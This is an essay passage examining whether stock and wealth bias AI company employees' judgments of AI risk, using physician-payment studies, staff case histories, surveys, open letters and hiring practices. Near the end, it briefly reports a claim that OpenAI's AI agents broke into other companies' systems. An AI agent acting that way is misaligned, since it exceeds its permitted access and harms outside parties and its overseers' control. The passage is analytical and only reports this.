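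The other main objection is that the payments come with useful information. Representatives usually describe a drug's benefits over the meal, and cancer treatment changes quickly, so a doctor might prescribe more because they have learned something true. Carey and colleagues tested this by checking whether patients lived longer. After a doctor's first payment for any cancer drug, their spending on cancer drugs rose by about 9 percent and they treated about 6 percent more patients with them, but survival did not improve. The results rule out a fall of more than 0.74 percentage points in the proportion of patients who died within a year. They calculated that this proportion should have fallen by about 2 points if the payments had led patients to benefit from new immunotherapies as much as clinical studies suggested.

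The newly treated patients were also at lower risk of dying before treatment, which should have lowered the death rate even if the drugs did nothing. Some of the drugs might have relieved symptoms or helped patients after the study ended. But the results are evidence against the claim that doctors mostly learn how to save lives at these meals.

Medicare pays doctors 104.3 percent of the average price of drugs they administer themselves, which may give them another financial reason to prescribe expensive cancer drugs. This margin is unlikely to explain the effect of meals, because an earlier study by Carey and two other economists found a similar increase, of about 5 percent, for prescription drugs on which doctors earned no such margin.

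### From meals to equity

A meal could influence a doctor through reciprocity, the feeling that a favor deserves something in return. DeJong told TCTMD that doctors find it hard to turn away a representative they have known for 15 years who brings lunch for the whole staff. A meal could also bring the drug to mind when a suitable patient arrives. The increase found by Carey and colleagues faded within a year, which is consistent with doctors gradually forgetting the visit, though a sense of obligation could fade too. Or the representative's selective account of the evidence may persuade the doctor, and the meal itself may have no effect. Mitchell and colleagues consider this plausible for denosumab.

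None of these influences depends on needing $20, so they should affect a rich doctor about as much as a poor one. This weakens the saturation argument's premise that money biases people according to what it is worth to them. In most of the laboratory experiments on reward size, bias also grew much less than the money did.

Studies of doctors' meals are hard to apply to AI equity because a doctor keeps the lunch whatever they prescribe, while an AI employee's shares are worth more if the company can sell its model. The studies show that influence doesn't require a financial stake in the decision, but they don't show what such a stake adds. Multiplying the effect of a $20 lunch therefore can't give an estimate of the effect of $20 million in stock.

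The implications for Adam Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash depend on why meals influence physicians. If the reason is that physicians hear selective information, cash pay would change little, because evaluators would still hear their colleagues' optimistic account of the company. If the reason is gratitude, a generous salary might influence an evaluator as much as stock does. If the reason is attention, equity would matter more, because a share price that an employee checks every morning keeps the company's success on their mind, and even a small holding might be enough to bias them.

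Medicare's fees are closer to equity, because a doctor who decides against an operation gives up the payment for it. But a doctor makes thousands of these decisions and earns a modest amount from each, whereas one decision about a frontier model could cost a senior employee millions. A doctor also usually meets the person a bad decision would harm, while an AI evaluator rarely does, so even an evaluator as devoted to humanity as a good doctor is to patients may have less to remind them of that commitment.

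## What individual AI staff did when money and caution conflicted

Researchers can compare thousands of doctors and executives, but there are only a few detailed public accounts of AI staff who had to weigh money against caution. These accounts can show that something happens but not how often, and each can be explained in more than one way.

### Jacob Coxon's unvested equity

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before their stock vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios.

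As a recent recruit, Coxon probably had a much smaller grant than the $44 million that employees held on average at the November listing, but he gave it up at a costly time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the company was aiming to list as early as mid-October. If Coxon had waited two more months, he would have owned stock that he could expect to sell on the public market soon.

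Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, where stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Quartz. That equity probably made it easier for him to leave Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that OpenAI's staff had thought less seriously about the stakes than Anthropic's. His remaining shares could gain value if his criticism hurt Anthropic, but they would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning.

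Other explanations are harder to dismiss. A researcher with his experience can find another well-paid job, so he gave up one equity grant but kept his career prospects. He had also had only four months to form the friendships and habits that Drake Thomas considers a much stronger influence than stock. He was still hoping to gain the equity, and in the experiments on anxiety and wishful thinking, people facing losses leaned toward optimism, while people hoping for gains did not. A colleague who had held a growing fortune in vested equity for five years might have found it harder to reach the same conclusion.

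Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He left because he expected that the pressure to race would force the company to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, staff can use the mission to persuade themselves to continue, without thinking about their shares.

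Two colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to Nolan, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees at AI companies are more concerned.

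Both men presumably own stock, and they wrote this about two months before the listing, so equity does not always stop people from saying alarming things in public. If Marks is right about seniority, that is also evidence against the idea that more stock makes people more complacent. But Anthropic's senior staff include many early recruits from the AI safety community, who were worried before they owned any shares. It is also easier to believe that AI in general is dangerous than to conclude that a particular model close to its launch date should not go on sale.

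### Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years, mostly on forecasting and policy. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a very broad range of tasks. His equity had already vested, so he should have kept all of it when he resigned. But OpenAI had drafted an exit agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company, and he could keep his equity only if he signed the agreement and did not revoke it. Kokotajlo understood that he would lose the equity in 60 days if he refused.

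Kokotajlo refused anyway. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth, and confirmed that he meant giving up $85 for every $15 the family had left. He gave the estimate in an online discussion started by simeon_c, who wanted donors to reward Kokotajlo for refusing.

These figures imply that the family had about $350,000 apart from the stock. At γ = 1, Kokotajlo's stake, measured in utility, was about 1.9, three times that of the invented researcher with $18 million of company stock and twenty times the analyst's. He had too little outside wealth for wealth saturation to explain his choice. His commitment to speaking freely explains it much better.

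Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. After the story caused an outcry, OpenAI told former employees in May 2024 that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released most former employees from existing ones.

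He hadn't expected things to end well, so the outcome does not make his refusal less impressive. A wish for fame also explains little of his decision. Before the outcry, he wrote that he was a bit scared of media attention, was not sure what he wanted to say about the company, and did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

However, he was choosing whether to stay silent in exchange for money. He knew what OpenAI was asking for and how much money he would lose by refusing, and commitment to a mission should help most with that kind of decision. It is less clear how equity affected his judgment while he worked there. Holding OpenAI stock did not prevent him from becoming more pessimistic about the company. But he had worried about AGI long before he joined, and in 2021 he drafted a scenario in which companies achieve it in 2027 and events start to go badly wrong. The stock could have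 made him an optimist only by changing a view he already held.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has described a similar choice. OpenAI fired him in 2024, shortly before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest. He says the company offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and that he declined. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, while he attributes the firing mainly to a memo he wrote about poor security and shared with the board. Freedom to speak was also valuable to him professionally, because he published a widely read series of essays on AI that June and later founded an investment firm.

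Some former employees speak against their financial interest without having resigned in protest. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho wrote that the frontier AI companies were overvalued and that their share prices could plausibly halve after they went public. He urged former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. Ho told Fortune (2026) that he had about $700,000 of shares he couldn't yet sell, so he would lose about $350,000 if that happened. Unlike the bankers who bought homes at the top of the housing boom, he thought an asset he held was overpriced. However, he was judging a share price rather than the safety of a model, and he had already left OpenAI.

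### Researchers who turned down Meta

In 2025, Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers with extraordinary pay packages. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes a reported offer of $250 million over four years to a cofounder of a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. According to the New York Times, the researcher, Matt Deitke, turned down about half as much before accepting this offer.

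Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, also turned Meta down at first. The Wall Street Journal reported that the offer could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, a description Meta disputed. He had a large financial reason to stay, because investors had just valued his company at $12 billion, so each 1 percent was worth $120 million on paper. He moved to Meta that October. Neither man's first refusal shows that money couldn't sway him, and Deitke's looks more like ordinary bargaining.

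Others turned down offers from Meta. Dario Amodei said in the summer of 2025 that many Anthropic employees had done so and that some would not even talk to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he had an interest in saying this. OpenAI fared worse, losing more than 20 people to Meta, reportedly including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. That is a small share of OpenAI's staff, which Particle News puts at roughly 4,000, but it doesn't show that nearly everyone refused, because Meta pursued only some of them.

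Staying could also pay very well. Someone who moves to Meta keeps their vested stock but normally forfeits the rest. OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers special bonuses that August, and later scrapped its six-month wait before equity vests. At Anthropic, the reward for staying was the rise in the share price. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, almost seven times as much. If an employee stayed to keep $15 million of unvested stock, it would have grown to about $100 million, or somewhat less because the company issued new shares.

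Nobody could have been sure of that in 2025, but buyers struggled to find sellers in the tender offer the following February, which suggests that many employees expected large gains. Turning down Meta could therefore have been financially sensible as well as principled. A refusal would show that mission outweighed money only if the person expected to be poorer for it.

Meta's offers also didn't set money against caution, because the researchers would have been building advanced AI at either company. A refusal may show loyalty to the current employer rather than concern about risk. In the research on dishonesty, commitment to other people or a group was associated with slightly less honesty. An employee who turns down $100 million out of loyalty to Anthropic has shown that they won't leave for more money, but the same loyalty could make it painful to conclude that Anthropic's new model is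 dangerous.

### Greg Brockman's journal

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the best-documented case of a founder thinking about his own fortune. His private journal became evidence when Elon Musk sued him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accusing them of betraying the company's charitable mission in order to enrich themselves. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years.

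In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit and its founders were arguing about how to raise much more money. One idea was to create a for-profit company that could attract investors and give staff a share. According to Local News Matters, Brockman and his cofounder Ilya Sutskever proposed a version in which Musk would hold a bare majority and each of them would hold 11 percent. The founders never adopted it. Late that summer, Brockman wrote in his journal, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He also asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

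Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reports that Brockman thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics." He therefore had both a mission-related and a financial reason to resist Musk. By November, he also worried about honesty. He and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and Brockman wrote that this would have been a lie if they changed its structure three months later. Days afterward, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions."

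Brockman was probably already rich in 2017. He had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that OpenAI initially paid him with a $10 million stake in Altman's family office. Musk's lawyers argued that such ties gave him a reason to side with Altman, according to The American Bazaar. Going from $10 million to $1 billion adds as much utility as going from $100,000 to $10 million if γ = 1, but only a hundredth as much if γ = 2. Brockman's question is what one would expect from someone with a low γ, although a line in a journal can't show how badly he wanted the money.

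On 4 May 2026, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes him as one of the company's largest individual shareholders. He explained the journal entry by saying that $1 billion would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not.

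That answer counts against the idea that a billionaire has no use for more money, particularly since Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. But it doesn't prove greed, because someone can keep shares to give them away later, or because they believe in the company.

Brockman defended himself by pointing to the mission. OpenAI's nonprofit owns a stake in the for-profit worth as much as $200 billion, which he said makes it one of the best-resourced charities in the world. OpenAI says Musk also wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and left after the others refused to let him control it. Both points may be right, but the for-profit made both the charity and Brockman rich, so we can't tell from the result whether the mission or the money mattered more to him.

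The trial also couldn't resolve whether money changed how Brockman judged the dangers of AI, because Musk's claims concerned promises to a donor and duties to a charity. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg before the trial that it was hard to see how OpenAI had defrauded Musk without an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary.

A private note about money does not show that anyone's judgment was distorted. Many founders wonder how rich their company could make them, and Brockman was writing about ownership and control rather than the safety of a model. Musk's lawyers also chose the lines that would hurt Brockman most. The journal could count in his favor, because he recorded his financial motive and worried about telling a lie, whereas people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning. Still, noticing a motive may not be enough to correct for it,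 as the agents in the valuation experiments showed.

### Wealth as freedom to leave

Outside wealth has a clearer effect on resignations than on judgment. Suppose resigning would cost an employee $2 million of unvested stock. At γ = 1, someone with $20 million of other wealth would lose as much utility as the invented analyst gains from the $200,000 bonus. Someone with $300,000 of other wealth would lose more than twenty times as much utility. The richer employee can also argue harder inside the company, because getting fired would not threaten their home or their children's education. Defenders of equity can fairly count this as a benefit, at least for staff who have already sold enough stock to be secure.

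But savings only help people act on a conclusion they have already reached. And if worried employees are more likely to leave when they are rich, the rich employees who remain will tend to be the confident ones. In the invented company below, wealth has no effect on anyone's judgment, but half of the worried rich employees resign, compared with a tenth of the worried employees who are not rich.

| | Rich employees | Other employees |
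|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Staff who think the work is too dangerous | 20 | 20 |
| Worried staff who resign | 10 | 2 |
| Worried share of those who remain | 11% | 18% |

Wealth would have changed only who could afford to leave. The share of worried staff across the whole company would have fallen from 20 to 15 percent without anyone changing their mind. Someone who surveyed the remaining staff might wrongly conclude that wealth had made people complacent, while an executive might wrongly take comfort from the fact that the employees with the least need for the money were the least worried.

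Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of what his family owned, which suggests that the pattern may be weaker than this. But a company can't count on every worried employee to be that determined.

### Resignations that people see and judgments they don't

Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days. An evaluator who stays and interprets 3 failures in 200 trials a little too generously attracts no attention, and may not realize they have done it. Nobody knows how many judgments are biased this way, so that number can't be compared with the number of principled resignations. Even a long list of people who gave up fortunes would be weak evidence about the colleagues who kept theirs.

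OpenAI's exit agreement made the publicly known cases even less representative. Kokotajlo has said that its non-disparagement clause was secret and that he could talk about it only because he had not signed. Until the company changed its policy, the public could not hear from those who had. Brockman's journal became public through a lawsuit brought by an estranged cofounder. Few other executives have had to explain their private thoughts about money in court, so there is no way to tell whether his were typical.

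It could be easier to study when staff resign than why. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety left after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. They may have needed years to become worried, or they may have waited for the money. Waiting would be understandable, but while they waited they might still have been helping to decide whether models were safe to release. Vesting does seem to affect when executives leave, since more chief executives left voluntarily after American companies let their stock options vest early.

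AI companies could look for the same pattern, because they know when each employee's equity vests and when the employee leaves. If staff who raise safety concerns tend to resign soon after a vesting date, money probably affects when they act on their concerns. Those records wouldn't identify employees whose equity kept them from becoming concerned.

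## What surveys, joint letters and hiring show about AI staff as a group

The employees in these accounts stood out because they resigned, turned down money or ended up in court. Surveys and joint letters cover hundreds or thousands of their colleagues. But almost none of this evidence includes how much stock each person owned, so it is better evidence of AI staff's views than of the reasons for them.

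### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey. It contacted people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them (15 percent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers in industry and academia both gave a median answer of 5 percent when asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

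A stake in AI could lead people to play down its dangers without noticeably lowering the industry figure. "Industry" could mean any company whose staff publish research, including ones that use AI without developing frontier models. If one in ten of the industry respondents worked for a frontier company and equity had halved all their estimates, the median for the whole group would hardly have changed. The survey also didn't ask about equity, and some academics have a financial interest in AI too, through start-ups, consulting or the hope of an industry job.

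People's views also affect where they work. If unusually worried researchers join AI companies to make them safer, and their equity then makes them less worried, they could end up giving the same answer as academics. There is a hint of this problem in the survey, where respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 percent and those who had thought little about it gave 5 percent. Frontier company staff probably think about it more than most, so the fairest comparison would be with academics who have thought about it as much.

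The estimates also varied with the wording of the question. A different random group answered a question about extinction caused specifically by humans being unable to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. A modest bias from equity would be hard to detect in estimates this unstable.

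Industry researchers did have slightly higher hopes than academics. Asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, they gave a median probability of 12.75 percent to extremely good outcomes, while academics gave 10 percent. Both groups gave 5 percent to extremely bad outcomes. Wishful thinking could explain the difference, but optimists could also be choosing to work in industry.

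A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), compared safety researchers with academics and industry staff. Of the 1,090 people contacted, 111 replied. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The gap between academics and industry staff could easily be chance, because fewer than 20 people from industry took part.

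The much larger gap between safety researchers and everyone else has several possible causes. Most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, which they had presumably joined because they were worried. Their funding and jobs also depend on the risks being real. Field found that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from safety research, which suggests that lack of exposure explains some of the disagreement. But people may also avoid reading about dangers they would rather not believe in.

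A survey limited to frontier company staff could avoid some of these problems. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) designed one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and planned to publish a report. The announced topics are employees' awareness of possible concerns, how companies handle them, the channels for reporting them, and what stops people from speaking up. The answers could show whether staff keep quiet to protect their equity. They would be less useful for detecting bias that staff don't notice in themselves, because people who have talked themselves out of a concern wouldn't report it.

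The journalist Jasmine Sun has asked researchers about their motives in hour-long, off-the-record interviews. In a podcast conversation with Qureshi in June 2026, she said they were motivated by a mix of optimism for humanity, a belief that the technology is coming whatever anyone does, and a wish to secure their own future. Some feared that AI would create a "permanent underclass" of people who could no longer earn a living. A smaller group seemed indifferent to whether humans stay in control. Interviews like these can reveal motives but can't establish how common they are.

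The fear of a permanent underclass is a problem for the wealth saturation argument. An employee with $10 million normally has more than they will ever need. But if they expect AI to make human work almost worthless, that money may have to support their children and grandchildren as well, and they could reasonably want much more. Stock in an AI company would be especially attractive to them, because it should be worth most in the future they fear. An employee who expects AI to make everything cheap and plentiful could instead care less about getting richer.

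### The 2023 letter at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, about 747 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Altman soon returned, most of the directors left, and the sale later went ahead.

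Money may explain some of the signatures, since many employees were about to sell stock and the company looked as if it might collapse. But a large share of the signers probably had little or nothing to sell. Pasricha reports in *Pro Weekly* that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 by the time of the crisis, so at least 395 had joined in between. Since 23 people didn't sign, at least 372 of the signers had been there for nine months or less. The tender offer can't have mattered much to most of these recruits, although they stood to lose stock that they expected to vest later.

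Distrust of the board could have produced the same letter. The directors had removed a popular chief executive without giving the staff a detailed reason, and the letter accused them of being unable to oversee the company. An employee with no equity might have agreed with that accusation. Ilya Sutskever, a board member, had voted to dismiss Altman, then said he regretted it and signed the letter. He may have been thinking of his shares, his colleagues or the survival of the company he had helped found.

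Loyalty and peer pressure probably mattered too. Once several hundred colleagues had signed, anyone who held back risked standing out, and might soon have been working for Altman again. The first signatures were therefore better evidence of what people thought than the last. Threatening to leave also carried fairly little risk, because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left and nobody would have to leave if the board gave in.

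When about 90 percent of OpenAI's staff had signed, an informal count found a lower rate among the researchers who had written a well-known OpenAI paper on interpreting language models. Five of the nine who still worked there had signed. This could mean that researchers interested in safety were more reluctant to take Altman's side, but the group is tiny, and someone noticed the lower rate only after looking through the names.

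The letter also reported that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Staff faced an unusually direct choice between the company and its stated purpose, and almost all of them chose the company. They may still have thought they were serving the mission. If they had all moved to Microsoft, they would probably have gone on building the same technology without OpenAI's nonprofit board overseeing them.

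Almost everyone signed, so differences in wealth or commitment can't explain much about who did, and even complete records of everyone's equity could hardly settle which explanation is right. The letter shows that staff would unite to save the company when their money, friendships and beliefs all favored doing so. But it is little evidence of how they would judge a test result, because the dispute wasn't about whether a particular model was safe.

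### "Pacing the Frontier"

A joint letter published on 28 July 2026 warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signers at 1,224, and Willison later gave it as 1,324. The post also includes estimates by Andrew Trask, who counted the signers at three companies and compared them with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

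| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn's employee counts are unreliable, so these percentages are rough. For example, Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, even after two more months of hiring.

The ranking is the opposite of what a simple theory about equity would predict. Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google's, even though a slowdown in AI should threaten their stock more, because Google's parent company earns much of its money from advertising. Anthropic's cofounders have the largest fortunes at stake, and at least five of the seven signed, including Dario Amodei, so owning a lot of AI stock clearly doesn't stop people from calling AI dangerous in public.

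Anthropic's rate is most likely high because it recruited many people who were already worried about AI. Its employees also had less to fear from signing, because both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so a junior employee who signed was agreeing with the company's leaders. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

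*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." They wanted governments to be able to arrange one later.

Each company also loses less from a slowdown that applies to everyone, because they all roughly keep their places. If one company stops alone, its customers and investors can move to competitors. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. The signers acknowledged the problem in their letter, which refers to intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

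Suppose an employee owns $10 million of company stock, which would lose half its value if the company stopped alone and a tenth if every company slowed together. Suppose also that the letter raised the chance of a joint slowdown by 5 percentage points, and that its 1,224 signers contributed equally. Signing would then cost the employee an expected $41. Writing a safety report with a one in ten chance of stopping the company's main model would cost the same employee an expected $500,000, about 12,000 times as much.

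These numbers are invented, and a chief executive's signature surely matters more than a junior engineer's. A joint slowdown might even benefit the leading companies by reducing their computing costs and making it harder for others to catch up. But under almost any plausible assumptions, signing cost an employee far less than stopping a model would. An employee could therefore sincerely want governments to be able to slow AI and still interpret a test of their own company's model too generously.

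The letter's careful wording makes individual signatures harder to interpret. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter understated the danger. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean recent security breaches, while many signers had the end of humanity in mind. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was reasonable to accept in return for broad support. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could therefore both have signed.

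Although 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter and only 3.3 percent signed the 2026 one, the difference is weak evidence that staff care much more about their company than about the danger of AI. The first letter concerned an emergency that threatened everyone's job, at a company small enough for people to notice who hadn't signed. Many employees may have ignored the second because they never sign petitions or thought their leaders had already spoken for them.

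### Who joins a company

Staff beliefs depend partly on whom a company hires. Every Anthropic candidate goes through a culture interview. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script, and other applicants remembered a more general question about safety decisions that reduce revenue. Meyer's *Mission as Management* attributes to TIME a version in which the interviewer asks whether candidates would accept losing the value of their stock if Anthropic withheld models it couldn't guarantee were safe.

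Two former employees told Axios that the question was not always part of the interview, though anonymous posts by applicants mention it in 2025. A source also said that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that he was concerned the company's financial incentives could make it harder to keep people committed to the mission. So even Anthropic's chief executive seems to doubt that all his staff have the motivation that defenders of equity attribute to them.

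The question is a sensible precaution, but candidates can easily guess the answer the company wants. Fore reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching before interviews, and that Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers. Suppose 60 of every 100 candidates would truly accept losing their stock and say so. If 30 of the other 40 give the same answer, 67 percent of those who pass are sincere, only slightly more than the 60 percent among all candidates. If only 10 do, 86 percent of those who pass are sincere.

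The question may also lead a company to reject some of the people it should want. One applicant wrote on an anonymous forum that they had "said no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0," and that the interviewer seemed to dislike the answer. The applicant could easily have hidden this financial motive. Someone who admits that money affects them might take more precautions against bias than a colleague who feels immune to it, as the students in the bargaining experiments did.

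Even a sincere answer has limits. A candidate who owns no Anthropic stock is predicting how they would feel about losing a fortune they have never had. The question also assumes that the company has already decided to stop, so it tests whether a candidate would accept the loss, not whether they would recognize an ambiguous danger before that decision, when recognizing it might cause the loss.

Anthropic's early hiring may have involved a more demanding test. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), a former employee, writing from memory, says a recruiter asked him in late 2022 or early 2023 whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and added that all the cofounders had done so. Such a pledge is better evidence of commitment than an interview answer because keeping it costs money, but a candidate might feel pressure to agree when a recruiter asks.

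The people hired in that period now make up at most 1.6 percent of Anthropic's staff. The company had roughly 5,300 employees in September 2026, up from the 85 that Pasricha reports for the start of 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there for about nine months. If he is roughly right, half the staff joined after investors had valued the company at $183 billion, when it was clear that the job could make them rich.

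### Who leaves

Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, although personal conflicts also played a part. Their departure removed some of OpenAI's most safety-minded people and created a company whose founders believed both that AI was dangerous and that they should build it.

OpenAI later lost more safety researchers, in what Fortune (2024) described as a wave of resignations among those working on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Daniel Kokotajlo couldn't speak for all of them, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and unprepared for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks. The resignations came within months of both the tender offer and the failed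 attempt to remove Altman, so their timing can't show whether cashing out made it easier to leave.

Worried people can also choose not to join. An OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that many people who fear extinction from AI refuse to join the company, and that those who do join often leave because of the stress. He thinks most of them leave because they feel sidelined or unhappy, not because they are forced out. Anthropic may be starting to lose such applicants too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

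There is still little evidence of how sudden wealth affects who stays. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing, but most holders can't yet sell most of their shares. Those who eventually leave could be employees who have concerns and can afford to act on them. They could also be people who came for the money and no longer have a reason to stay, in which case the remaining staff would be more committed on average. A count of departures couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

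Anthropic has considered making ordinary employees, not just executives, sell their stock on fixed schedules, according to The Information. Such a rule would stop employees from selling ahead of bad news that only insiders know. It would also make departures easier to study, because employees couldn't choose to sell when they were planning to leave.

### How a company can be biased when its staff are not

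Selection alone can skew a company's overall view. Most frontier AI staff presumably choose the company they trust most, or come to trust the one that hired them. Each company may therefore be full of people who sincerely believe the world is safer with their company in the lead, although they can't all be right. If every company accepts more risk for this reason, the industry moves faster than any of its employees would like.

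The way a company makes decisions can have a similar effect. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30 percent chance of passing a safety test by luck. After each failure, the developers make a change that they wrongly believe has fixed the problem, then test the model again. The company releases the model once it passes. If they run up to five tests, the unsafe model has an 83 percent chance of reaching the public, even though every evaluator reports every result honestly.

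This procedure can arise without anyone designing it to make money. When a model fails, people naturally look for a fault in the model or the test, but when it passes, they have no obvious reason to look again. If the company instead had the same evaluators always run five tests, and released the model only if it passed at least three, the unsafe model's chance of release would fall to 16 percent.

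Deadlines and the division of work can also make a release more likely. Executives may give evaluators two weeks for a test that needs six, and the evaluators may accurately report that they found no serious problem in the time they had. Someone who objects may expect the company to replace them with someone less careful. If enough employees reason this way, the company can go ahead with a release that most of them privately oppose.

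These mechanisms limit what any change in pay could achieve. Even if a company paid its evaluators in cash, hired only people who were already rich, and confirmed that everyone was devoted to the mission, it could still release an unsafe model because it stopped testing after the first pass. Outside auditors and fixed rules for release would address this problem more directly. But equity could still make the problem worse, because the executives who set the deadlines and rules usually own the most stock.

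Companies sometimes act against their apparent financial interest. Axios notes that Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model over safety concerns, and that it lost government contracts by refusing the US military unrestricted use of its technology. Altman has said that OpenAI paused its own model training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems. It is unclear how much these decisions cost the companies, because caution can also attract customers and avoid lawsuits. Anthropic's Claude app reached first place in US app stores after the company's dispute with the military.

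### The study that is missing

None of this evidence links a person's judgment of risk to their finances. A study that did so would need data on each participant's vested and unvested equity, their outside wealth and the date they joined. It would also need a measure of their commitment from before they joined, such as past donations or earlier work on AI safety, because people may exaggerate it once they have a lot of money at stake.

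Participants could all read the same ambiguous test results and estimate how dangerous the model was. A randomly chosen half would believe the model was their own company's, and the rest would believe it was a competitor's. If people judged their own company's model more leniently, the researchers could check whether the difference grew with equity. They could also check whether it shrank with outside wealth or earlier commitment, but they would have to compare people with similar stakes.

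To detect selection, the study should include people who turned down job offers and people who left, as well as current staff. Cameron cites estimates that the listing made nearly every Anthropic employee a millionaire, so a sample of current staff alone would include few people with little at stake.

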